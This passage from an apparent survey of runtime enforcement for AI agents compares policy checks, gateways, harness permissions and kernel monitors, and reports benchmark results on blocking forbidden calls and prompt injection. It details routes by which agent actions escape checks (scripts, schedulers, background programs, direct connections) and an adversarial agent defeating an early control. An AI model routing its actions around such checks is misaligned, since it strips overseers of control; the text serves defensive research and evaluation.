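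A person then has to decide whether the function and the constraints match what the policy means. Reviewing concrete cases is probably easier than reviewing code. A sales manager may not understand the Python but can easily say whether last month's report should have reached the assistant.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a later system, JevAct, which divides a policy into smaller parts. A model reads the policy and writes yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data. It also writes a logical rule for combining the answers, and code to calculate facts such as dates and amounts. When the agent requests a change, the code runs and a second model answers the questions.

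An airline's cancellation policy shows why the logical rule is necessary. A customer may cancel if any one of four conditions holds, for example if they booked within the last 24 hours or the airline cancelled the flight. A check that required a "yes" to every question would block nearly every cancellation.

A check can also make mistakes when nobody has discussed a condition. The policy for a telecoms help desk includes turning on roaming for customers who are travelling. If nobody had asked whether the customer was travelling, an early version of the compiled check could assume they weren't and treat this step as settled. The designers added an instruction not to rule out a condition until somebody has discussed it.

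Two of JevAct's design choices make it unsuitable for strict enforcement. It drops a question if the second model confidently finds a violation in more than 10% of a tool's sample calls. This removes questions that are hard to answer, but could also remove a rule that agents often break. And after the agent has revised a change twice, JevAct lets the next attempt through unchecked. That limit makes sense for improving a customer-service agent, but not for enforcing a rule against sending out customer records.

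In a single run of 50 airline tasks, the coded checks provided most of the benefit. The agent's success rate was 50% without JevAct, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. These figures are too rough to show whether using both is better than using the code alone, but they suggest putting as much of a policy into code as the available data allows.

### What verification proves

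After testing, VeriGuard tries to prove that the function always satisfies its constraints. The proof has this form:

{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

It means that if the conditions *C*_pre hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*_post will hold when it finishes. For the sales policy, the proof could show that the function approves an email with sales figures only if every recipient is on the leadership list. Tests can't show this, because they cover only the cases that a person or program came up with.

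The proof doesn't establish that the constraints match what the policy means. A model writes both the function and the constraints from the same sentence, so a misreading can end up in both. If the model takes "the leadership team" to include every team leader in the company, the proof will succeed and the agent may send the figures to all of them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is sound only if the user confirms that the constraints reflect what they meant.

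ActGov verifies a whole set of rules. Administrators state a property that must always hold, such as "no message goes to an address taken from untrusted text." A solver then searches all possible combinations of recorded facts for one where the rules would permit a violation. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. This can expose a conflict that a reviewer would miss among dozens of rules, but the search covers only the facts as recorded, so it can't reveal that the model will later misread an email.

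Tether's proofs have a similar limit. Sistla and colleagues proved that their policy maintains seven properties over any sequence of actions, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if the session starts without any. But the proofs assume that Tether correctly infers each command's actions, and the failures they report were in the software that does this. In their tests, an adversarial agent got around an early version in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file several names. The success rate fell to zero after the researchers fixed such gaps.

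Even a correct translation of the policy may not catch every wrong call. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 calls that would change data, of which 101 were wrong. Of the wrong calls, 42 passed all the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's or telecoms company's policy, not what the customer had asked for. For example, an agent can follow every rule about cancellations and still cancel the wrong booking. Catching this mistake requires a rule drawn from the request itself, as in Progent and ActGov, or a model that compares the request with the call.

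## Which actions never reach the check?

A check can evaluate only the calls that reach it, however good its rules are. When the sales agent calls a mail tool behind a gateway to send the report, the gateway can hold the call. If the agent instead runs a script that contacts a mail service directly, the gateway receives nothing, and its log looks the same as if no email had been sent.

An action path is a route by which an agent's decision becomes an effect. Coverage is the share of an agent's action paths that pass through an enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires full coverage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the principle to agents and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through an enforcement point.

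### Fifteen paths

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, tried to make coverage measurable. They listed 15 action paths and eight placements for a check, worked out on paper which paths each placement covers, and then tested part of the result on running systems. They sort the outcomes like this:

- An action is **checked** if its route crosses an enforcement point. The sales email is checked when it goes through the gateway.
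- An action is **bypassed** if its route crosses no enforcement point and nothing blocks it. The script's email is bypassed if the network lets it out.
- An action is **prevented** if something outside the policy blocks its route. The script's email is prevented if a network filter drops the connection.

Toyoda and colleagues mark some results as conditional because they depend on how an organisation has wired its system. The table condenses their analysis for three of the placements. It gives the number of paths in each class that a check would cover, with "depends" marking the conditional results.

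| Class of path | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tool servers over the network (1 path) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to tool servers on the same machine (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Work inside the harness's own process (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Programs that the harness starts (2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Connections that aren't tool calls (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tools that call other tools (1) | Depends | 0 | 1 |
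| Work handed to another agent (1) | Depends | Depends | 1 |
| Tasks handed to a scheduler or similar service (1) | 0 | 0 | Depends |
| Effects and messages outside the tool-call mechanism (3) | 0 (1 depends) | 0 | 3 |
| **Checked, out of 15** | **1** | **5** | **13** |

The plain gateway does badly because it covers only the network connection to remote tool servers. Many tool servers run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with the harness through local channels, so even ordinary tool calls can bypass the gateway.

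Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- file or network operations that the harness's own process carries out directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- tasks handed to a scheduler, which runs them later and outside the agent's own processes
- programs that keep running after the call that started them has finished
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness, for example to ask the user for input

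Background programs and scheduled jobs can act long after the agent's tool call has been checked. A harness can check the command that starts a background program, but not what the program does an hour later. Scheduled jobs are also hard to trace back to the agent, because another service starts them.

The entry for direct operations probably makes harness checks look weaker than they are. Toyoda and colleagues count this path as bypassing harness permissions, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples. But Claude Code applies its permission rules before a tool runs, so it can refuse the agent's request to edit a file. It doesn't separately check the file operation that the tool's code then performs. That gap matters if the tool is faulty or malicious, but much less if the worry is that the agent will edit the wrong file.

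The list may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up with two AI models, each side proposing paths and reviewing the others' proposals, and nobody has shown that it is exhaustive. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts side effects by what they change, including an agent's stored memory and the automated workflows that build and release software. The 15 paths have no separate entry for either. A count such as 13 of 15 therefore measures coverage of this list, which may differ from coverage of everything an agent can do.

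### What the kernel gives up

A check in the kernel covers at most 13 paths. That count assumes hooks at every relevant place in the kernel, and it includes systems that only observe. A kernel check misses tools that work purely in memory, and it can follow a task handed to a scheduler only if the eventual work passes a place it monitors.

Kernel records cover more operations, but they don't identify the tool or conversation behind each one. They also include activity from unrelated programs on the machine.

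Toyoda and colleagues sorted several dozen existing systems by placement, relying mostly on source code and documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and kernel-level systems were rare. This is understandable because gateways are easier to install and their records are easier to read, but it means that many of the available controls are of the type that covers the fewest actions.

### Does adding a gateway to harness checks help?

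According to Toyoda and colleagues, an organisation that already uses harness permissions doesn't widen its coverage by adding a gateway in front of its remote tool servers. Both setups check the same five paths, because the harness already checks calls to remote servers and the gateway only checks them again.

The second check still has some value. The gateway receives the request as the harness sent it, including its headers, and the harness adds the session context that the gateway lacks. The gateway also keeps working if an attacker has subverted the harness, the possibility that led Errico to distrust checks inside the agent's software.

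The claim that coverage stays the same is slightly too strong, though. In the analysis of a gateway alone, three paths are conditional: work handed to another agent, tools that call other tools, and protocol messages other than tool calls. When harness checks are added to the same kind of gateway, the first path stays conditional, but the last two appear as bypassed. Adding harness checks shouldn't stop a gateway from examining traffic it could examine before, so the combination could presumably still cover those two paths if someone configured the gateway for them. The five paths that escape every placement below the kernel would remain uncovered either way.

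### Forced egress

A gateway covers more of an agent's actions when the agent can't connect around it. Forced egress is a network set-up that blocks every outgoing connection except those through an approved route. If a script tries to connect directly to a mail service, the connection fails, and the agent has to use the mail tool behind the gateway.

In theory, forced egress changes direct network connections from bypassed to prevented. It may also stop some effects that the model's output causes without a tool call, if those effects need a connection. If an organisation also routes the tool servers on the agent's own machine through the gateway, the gateway checks three paths and the network filter prevents a fourth.

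Prevention is cruder than checking because a network filter's decision isn't based on the email's recipient or contents, and the filter blocks legitimate downloads as readily as leaks. If the agent needs a blocked download, somebody has to approve a route for it, and each approved route needs its own controls. Forced egress also doesn't cover files on the agent's machine or programs that communicate locally, so Khan added separate controls for those.

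Whether forced egress would have prevented the PocketOS deletion depends on which routes the company had approved. It would have stopped the agent's direct request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, if Railway could be reached only through a checked route. But an agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway might well need to connect to it. If the company had approved direct connections for that reason, the deletion would have gone through.

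### What the tests found

The figures so far come from analysis. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues built a working version of each placement and compared the decisions the control logged with the events a separate sensor observed in the kernel. They didn't rely on the control's records alone, because a control can't log an action that never reached it.

Each test ran in roughly this order:

1. The test software started the harness and the control, then issued an action that the policy had to deny. It continued only if the control refused the action and recorded the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up could make actions look as if they had bypassed it.
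2. It replayed a fixed list of 15 actions through the harness. No language model took part, so every run contained the same actions.
3. It collected the control's decisions and the kernel sensor's observations.
4. It matched the two. An action that took effect without a decision counted as bypassed. A denial counted only if the kernel sensor found no trace of the action.

The 15 tested actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over the network, tool calls to a server on the same machine, direct operations by the harness's process, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including every conditional one, come from analysis alone. The tests covered only one of the five paths that escape every placement below the kernel.

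For the actions tested, the results below the kernel matched the analysis. A plain gateway recorded decisions only for tool calls over the network. Forced egress stopped both direct network connections, as the kernel sensor confirmed. Routing local tool servers through the gateway brought their calls under the check too. Most runs used the Pi harness, with the enforcement module from Microsoft's toolkit as the gateway. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts for the plain gateway.

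The most informative comparison is between harness checks combined with a gateway and ActPlane, the kernel-level system.

| Actions in the test | Harness checks plus a gateway | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | All 7 checked | None checked |
| 8 other actions (file writes, process launches, network connections and access to credentials) | None checked | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |
| **Took effect without a check** | **8 of 15** | **8 of 15** |

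ActPlane missed the tool calls because none of its hooks covered the channels they used. The other action it missed was a type of network message that its documentation already lists as a gap. A check in the kernel should cover tool calls to both remote and local servers, so a buyer who relied on the theoretical figure would have expected a much better result. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions the researchers tried, so it covered no actions there.

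The two controls missed almost entirely different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, and forced egress had stopped the remaining action, a network message, in other runs. Nobody ran all three together, but the result supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers, such as harness checks and kernel-level monitoring.

Eight out of 15 is a poor estimate of how often real agents' actions escape checks. The researchers chose the list of actions, and eight of them weren't tool calls. An office agent that only queries a database and sends mail might have nearly all its actions checked, while a coding agent that mostly runs programs could do worse. In the analysis, harness permissions do check programs started through a tool, but that path wasn't among the four tested, so the result doesn't show that those permissions miss ordinary shell commands. The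 test's process launches seem to have come directly from the harness's process.

### An action can cross the check and still escape the rule

An action counts as "checked" if its route crossed an enforcement point, even if the rule there was wrong or the control was only observing. Across all the runs, Toyoda and colleagues describe one denial by ActPlane and one by a policy engine inside the harness. They say a single denial doesn't establish how well a control enforces its policy.

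A rule can also miss an action because it names one tool when other tools can do the same thing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval before its agent emails anyone outside. The agent instead adds an outside participant to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person an invitation with the meeting's details. The calendar call may well pass through the gateway, but the approval rule covers only email. Tallam's remedy is to attach the approval to the ability to send information outside, whichever tool the agent uses. Someone then has to work out which tools have that ability, and a calendar is easy to overlook.

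Similar gaps can arise within one product when some tools get less scrutiny than others. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested the automatic mode of Claude Code, in which a model reviews some of the agent's actions. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model because the software treated them as permitted file edits. If an agent can achieve the same effect with a shell command or a file edit, the model may therefore review the command but not the edit.

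*Metis* (Yu, 2026) concludes that a permission gate should report which routes to an effect it covers. Yu's agent software sends built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools through one gate, which gave the expected decision in all ten test cases across five ways of invoking a tool. The cases were handmade and run once each, and Yu compared only the decisions, without carrying out the actions. Yu also assumes that each tool's declared needs are accurate, so a tool with a hidden side effect could pass the gate and still do harm.

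### A withdrawn claim of complete coverage

Even someone who designs a whole system around a single check can overestimate its coverage. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox and are supposed to reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel controls. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths.

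Son later rebuilt the test that lists the paths, and withdrew the claim. The new list had 59 paths, of which 43 went through the gateway. Ten others only read descriptive information or touched nothing that needed protection. The remaining six reached real resources without a check, by storing or retrieving data or passing messages. Son published the gap and plans to close it in a later version.

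The revised figures also show how much a coverage percentage depends on what goes into the total:

| What the total includes | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every path on the list | 43 of 59 | 73% |
| Only paths that reach something needing protection | 43 of 49 | 88% |
| Only the sandbox functions and MCP tools that need a check | 35 of 35 | 100% |

The second and third shares are calculated from Son's counts. All three percentages accurately describe the same system on the same day. The 88% figure is probably the most useful to a buyer because it leaves out paths that can't affect anything, which don't need a check, but includes the ungated system calls, whose omission would hide the problem. It still depends on Son having found every path, and it excludes flaws in the kernel and errors in the software that isolates the agents.

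The gateway in Son's tests also made mistakes on calls it did examine. It examined all 101 calls in a set that Son had labelled in advance, but let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

### Seven points in an agent's run

Counting paths doesn't show how early a check can act. Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's run where a governance system could intervene. The sales task shows what a check might do at each one.

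| Point | What a check could do |
|---|---|
| Plan formation | Reject a plan to email customer data to a partner |
| Context retrieval | Keep the customer table out of the agent's reach |
| Tool selection | Refuse the mail tool if the employee asked only for a draft |
| Argument generation | Remove an outside address |
| Action commit | Hold the finished call before the mail server receives it |
| Output return | Examine the mail server's reply before the model reads it |
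| Audit emission | Confirm that the record of the email is complete |

Tallam proposes a score called mediation coverage, the fraction of these points where a system can intervene. A check scores 1/7 if it acts only when the finished call is about to leave. Tallam says most existing systems act at this point, and it is the last one where they can stop an action without having to undo it. Plan formation offers the widest view of what the agent intends, but current agent software rarely lets other programs intervene at that stage, which limits the score a product can reach.

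The score is easy to calculate, but it weights every point equally, although Tallam acknowledges that the points differ in defensive value. A system that acted only on the final call would score 1/7, yet it could stop every email that reached it, including one whose recipient changed at the last moment. A system that acted at the other six points would score 6/7 and could still fail to stop that email.

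Tallam's score is also based on stages of an agent's run, while the 15 paths are separate routes to an effect. A harness could offer hooks at all seven stages for its own tools and still miss a background program that one of those tools started. A kernel-level check might observe nearly every path, but only at the moment an action takes effect. A buyer would therefore want both figures. Tallam proposes the score but doesn't report results for products in use.

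### What to ask about a coverage claim

A vendor can truthfully say that its product "checks every tool call" even if many of an agent's actions go unchecked. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for systems that approve high-risk actions, says that a claim about a deployment must state which effects it protects, which other routes to those effects the organisation has closed off, and which failures it does not cover. For the sales agent, the protected effect might be "sending company data to an outside address". The claim would then have to account for the calendar, file sharing and the shell as well as the mail tool.

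A buyer can turn this into more specific questions:

- **Which harness and version does the claim apply to?** HOL's *Non-coverage contract*, a public page from a security vendor, lists known gaps separately for each harness and for stable and early releases. This is still the vendor's own account, but it gives a customer something definite to test. HOL explains that a listed gap means only that public evidence doesn't support calling the action protected, and that another control may cover it.
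- **Can the control block each action, or does it only record it?** *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends labelling any connection that only observes, and leaving unprotected routes out of a claim about enforcement. A trial in log-only mode can reveal missing connections, but it can't show that the control would have stopped anything.
- **What happens when the control fails?** HOL marks some of its connections as failing open, which means that the agent's actions can continue when the check breaks. Coverage measured on a good day doesn't apply during an outage.
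- **What does the percentage count?** The answer should include the list of paths, any paths left out and the reasons for leaving them out.
- **Has anyone tested the other routes?** *ZeroGate* advises an operator to try to reach the protected system directly with the agent's real credentials, and then to stop the check and confirm that no other process can carry out the action. If the attempt succeeds, the check is optional. By this standard, the paper concedes, its own research prototype falls short against a hostile holder of its access token.

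The evidence should also come from outside the control's own log. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) explains that such a log can't reveal an effect that bypassed every record the control keeps. The remedy is to compare the log with a complete record that somebody else controls. For the sales agent, the company could compare the gateway's log with the mail server's list of sent messages. Any message that appears only on the mail server must have taken another route. This comparison finds leaks after they have happened, so it doesn't replace a check where prevention matters. It also misses effects that the second record doesn't capture, such as a message that a script sent through an outside service instead of the company's mail server.

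A coverage result is also no longer valid once the agent's access changes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* gives no guarantee for any route to a side effect that a deployment leaves unchecked, and pairs each family of effects with tests for ways around the check. If someone later gives the sales agent a shell tool, the company needs to repeat those tests, even if the gateway hasn't changed.

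## Does checking calls prevent harm, and does the agent still finish its work?

A check that refused every call would prevent all the harm an agent can do through its tools, but the agent would be useless. Experiments therefore need to measure both how many harmful actions the check stops and how much legitimate work the agent still finishes. In the experiments so far, checks reliably stop the calls their rules forbid, but the effect on how much work agents finish ranges from a clear gain to an almost complete loss.

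### Forbidden calls in a customer-service test

Several of these experiments use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. A second model plays the customer. The agent receives the company's written policy, along with tools to read and change its database. It solves a task if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the required information.

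In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) turned the enforceable part of these policies into 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks, once per task under each of three conditions. The first condition had no check. In the second, an agent whose call was refused received only a notice that the call had not run. In the third, the notice also named the broken rule and suggested what to do about it.

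Without a check, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 attempts (2%). In most cases, the agent had skipped a required earlier step, or the booking or account wasn't in a state that allowed the change. The true number could be higher, because the researchers couldn't determine afterwards whether a customer had agreed to a change.

The check stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. This follows from the design, since the software runs only the calls it has allowed. It confirms that the enforcement worked, but it doesn't show that the 45 rules capture everything in the written policies.

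Counting all 1,702 stopped calls also overstates the harm prevented. Of these, 551 were invalid, mostly because telecom agents tried to use tools that belonged to the customer. Invalid calls changed nothing even without the check. Another 164 broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 72 failed because of faults in the connecting software. Many of these last 236 calls, 14% of the total, were probably false blocks, meaning refusals of calls the organisation would have wanted to allow.

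The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| **All** | **72.7%** | **68.9%** | **70.9%** |

The 3.8-point drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. If the check made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The 1.8-point drop with explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the check may still reduce task success. In a further test, the 4B model attempted 100 tasks four times each, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 82.2%.

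The loss came from retail tasks, where success with explanations fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. Success rose by about 2.5 points on both airline and telecom tasks. One of the rules stricter than the benchmark's policy allowed only one modification per retail order and stopped 158 calls. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the researchers translated the policy into rules, rather than from checking itself.

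Sankar and colleagues also tried two other checks on the same tasks: ToolSafe, in which a trained model reviews each call, and Progent, which writes rules for each task. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of attempts with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. Neither rate differed significantly from the 2.0% with no check. But the researchers counted violations using LEANGUARD's rules, so the comparison shows little about which check would work better under another policy.

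### Does explaining a refusal help?

The direct comparison between bare refusals and refusals with explanations (68.9% against 70.9%, p = 0.13) doesn't establish that explanations help the agent finish its work, even though only the loss with bare refusals was statistically significant.

The evidence that explanations change the agent's behaviour is stronger. Agents given a bare refusal often tried the same call again, and explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With explanations, agents met the missing requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm, and then completed the action in 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% with bare refusals (p = 0.02). Both shares are low partly because many of the refused actions should never have happened.

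The 27B model did worse when refusals came with explanations, but the explanations probably weren't the cause. It solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed in the run with explanations. In 35 of those failures, the agent never received a refusal, so there was nothing to explain. The simulated customer can behave differently each time, and with only one attempt per task, that variation can affect the results a lot.

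Software might sometimes be able to correct a call instead of explaining the problem. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument and searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. They found one for 88 of the refusals, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only after the tasks had ended, so the study doesn't show whether agents would have finished more work with these corrections.

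### How a refusal can raise task success

Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task when the call would have caused damage that nobody could repair. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The attempt can go wrong like this:

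1. The agent believes the customer and requests the cancellation.
2. The airline's tool cancels the booking without checking the policy.
3. The tool reports no error, so the agent tells the customer that everything went well. The booking is gone, and the task has failed.

Reddy and colleagues placed a small program, which they call a gate, in front of the tool. It looks up the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken. If the booking doesn't qualify, the gate refuses the cancellation and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can explain the policy to the customer. The database correctly stays unchanged. Agents solved this task in all 16 attempts with the gates in place, and at most once in 16 without them.

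The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, on 50 airline tasks with five attempts each. Four gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused a tool call.

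Some gates were much more useful than others. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task and counted the block as right if the solution also avoided that call. They audited the four gates and a fifth they had left out, which covered the rule for basic economy tickets.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Right | Wrong | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
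| Cancellation must meet the policy | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Rule for basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal reduced success. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though it was fixed code that gave the same answer every time, and such code can apply a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. Removing any single gate had a small effect that may be partly noise, but the results give no reason to assume that more rules are better.

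The gates also helped little where tools already enforced the policy. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and leaves the order unchanged, so a gate mostly repeats the tool's own check. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be chance. The drop came largely from a bug in the gates, which refused corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. In BFCL, a separate function-calling benchmark, a gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

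An agent also has to find something else to do after a refusal. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. The gates raised the success rate of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment. Results got worse on three tasks where gates fired. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

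Sankar and colleagues found a much smaller gain on the airline tasks, 2.4 points with explanations. Their models already solved 68.8% of those tasks without a check, so they probably made fewer mistakes that a check could prevent. How much checking helps an agent finish its work therefore depends on how often the agent would otherwise take forbidden actions that can't be undone.

### Is it the verdict or the second chance?

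A refusal also makes an agent reconsider, which might help even if the refusal was arbitrary. *Think Before You Act* tested this with JevAct, the system that combines code with a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one condition, the researchers sent back each data-changing call once without checking it.

Sending every call back to GPT-4.1 raised the share of airline tasks it solved in all three attempts only from 26% to 28%, compared with 40% under JevAct. For gpt-oss-120b, sending every call back raised that share from 32% to 42%, the same gain as with JevAct. Sending back random calls about as often as JevAct did worked equally well, so this model's gain may have come from the chance to reconsider rather than from the quality of the check.

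On telecom tasks, JevAct improved the results of all eight agents tested, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the simulated customer. With the original customer model, Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 39.5% of tasks in all three attempts to 80.7%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 went from 74.6% to 82.5%. Telecom agents often failed by giving up too early, and JevAct includes a check for that, so these gains don't measure how well it prevents forbidden actions.

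### Preventing attacks by preventing work

Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark with ordinary tasks and prompt injection attacks. The attacks are either direct (in the user's message) or indirect (in material the agent reads).

Across the five models, the check reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

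| Area | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the check | Direct attacks that succeeded, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0% | 55.0% → 0% |
| Files on a computer | 22.2% → 3.0% | No such attacks |

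Agents completed fewer tasks mainly because of the permissions the researchers chose. They could read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything, so they couldn't book a trip or place a trade, no matter who asked. In the medical tests, the check also blocked patient registration, which accounted for about half of the lost tasks.

The perfect score against attacks in travel and finance is therefore weak evidence for how well a check would work if it let agents do their jobs. Telecom is better evidence, because its ordinary tasks rarely required the agent to change anything. There, the check stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing ordinary work. A company could expect a similar result for an agent that only looks things up. For the sales agent, which has to send email, the company would need to know how many attacks get through once sending email is allowed,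 which this test doesn't measure.

Some attacks succeeded without any forbidden call. The check allowed no calls that changed anything in the 289 attacks that got past it. The harm was in what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't stop. For example, the agent stated a wrong bill amount or asked for the customer's card details.

The DTap attacks were also written in advance. An attacker that adapts to the defence can find gaps that fixed attacks miss, as Sistla and colleagues' adversarial agent did with an early version of Tether.

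### Violations inside scripts

Most benchmarks examine only the tool call, so they can't show whether a check catches a forbidden action inside a script. Zheng and colleagues built their own benchmark to test this with ActPlane, their kernel-level system. They took 38 rules from the instructions in 15 software projects and had an agent write five sessions for each:

- Two sessions obeyed the rule, but came close to breaking it or looked like a violation.
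- One session broke the rule directly, through a tool call.
- One session broke it through a script the agent had written earlier.
- One session hid the violation in a file that looked harmless.

The researchers replayed all 190 sessions and let the tested agent continue each one for up to five more steps. A model then judged the outcome, which counted as correct if the agent went back to following the rule in a session with a violation, or if the check didn't wrongly interfere in a session without one.

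The evaluation compared ActPlane with three checks that operate on prompts or tool calls: a model that judges each call, a text-pattern matcher, and FIDES, which tracks labels on data. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations.

| Check | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Wrong interference, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
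| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The checks performed similarly to one another on direct violations and on sessions that obeyed the rules. ActPlane did better mainly on violations in scripts and hidden files. The three checks above the kernel had almost no correct outcomes on hidden violations.

Zheng and colleagues designed both the benchmark and ActPlane, the system that did best on it. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, the kind ActPlane was built to catch, so the overall scores would be closer in a test with mostly direct violations. The ranking was the same when the researchers repeated the test with a different model. Despite the benchmark's limits, the result supports the argument that a check on tool calls can miss much of what a coding agent does.

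ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 (24%) of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules. This rate is high partly because the researchers wrote those sessions to resemble violations. Nearly all the errors came from rules that were too broad.

Explanations made a much bigger difference here than in Sankar and colleagues' tests. ActPlane detected about as many violations without explanations as with them, but the agent then complied in only 31% of cases without an explanation and 98% with one. The number of sessions with wrong interference also rose, from 1 without explanations to 18 with them. Zheng and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps agents obeyed the refusals they understood, including mistaken ones, and worked around the others.

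### Unsafe tasks at work

Zheng and colleagues then used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark built by others. Each of its 361 tasks is a workplace request that would require an unsafe action, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote rules for ActPlane to enforce. It wrote no rules for 58 of the tasks, because their descriptions included nothing that the kernel could observe.

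With ActPlane, unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28, a 74% reduction. The remaining failures were harmful messages, files with harmful content, and changes inside a remote service, which ActPlane's hooks didn't cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

The model could often read about the harmful action in the task description, which made the rules easier to write. It would have had less information if the harmful instruction had been hidden in an email that the agent opened later. The results also don't show how much useful work the agents completed, so an agent that stopped early could count as a success.

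A smaller test did measure coding work, using 21 tasks from another benchmark, OctoBench. ActPlane raised the score for doing what the user asked by 9.9 points and the score for implementation and testing by 9.7 points. The researchers chose these tasks out of 217 because they included requirements that ActPlane could enforce, so the gains may not apply to coding tasks in general.

### How often do checks block legitimate work?

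Published rates of false blocks vary widely. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest, from tests of agents on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Its guardrails use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for missing arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. Without the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios. With them, it failed only 2 of those 429 (0.5%) and passed 30 of the 151 it had previously failed.

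These numbers are encouraging, but they concern ordinary mistakes more than forbidden actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and judged the results, so the guardrails and the scoring may miss the same problems. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three in the benchmark.

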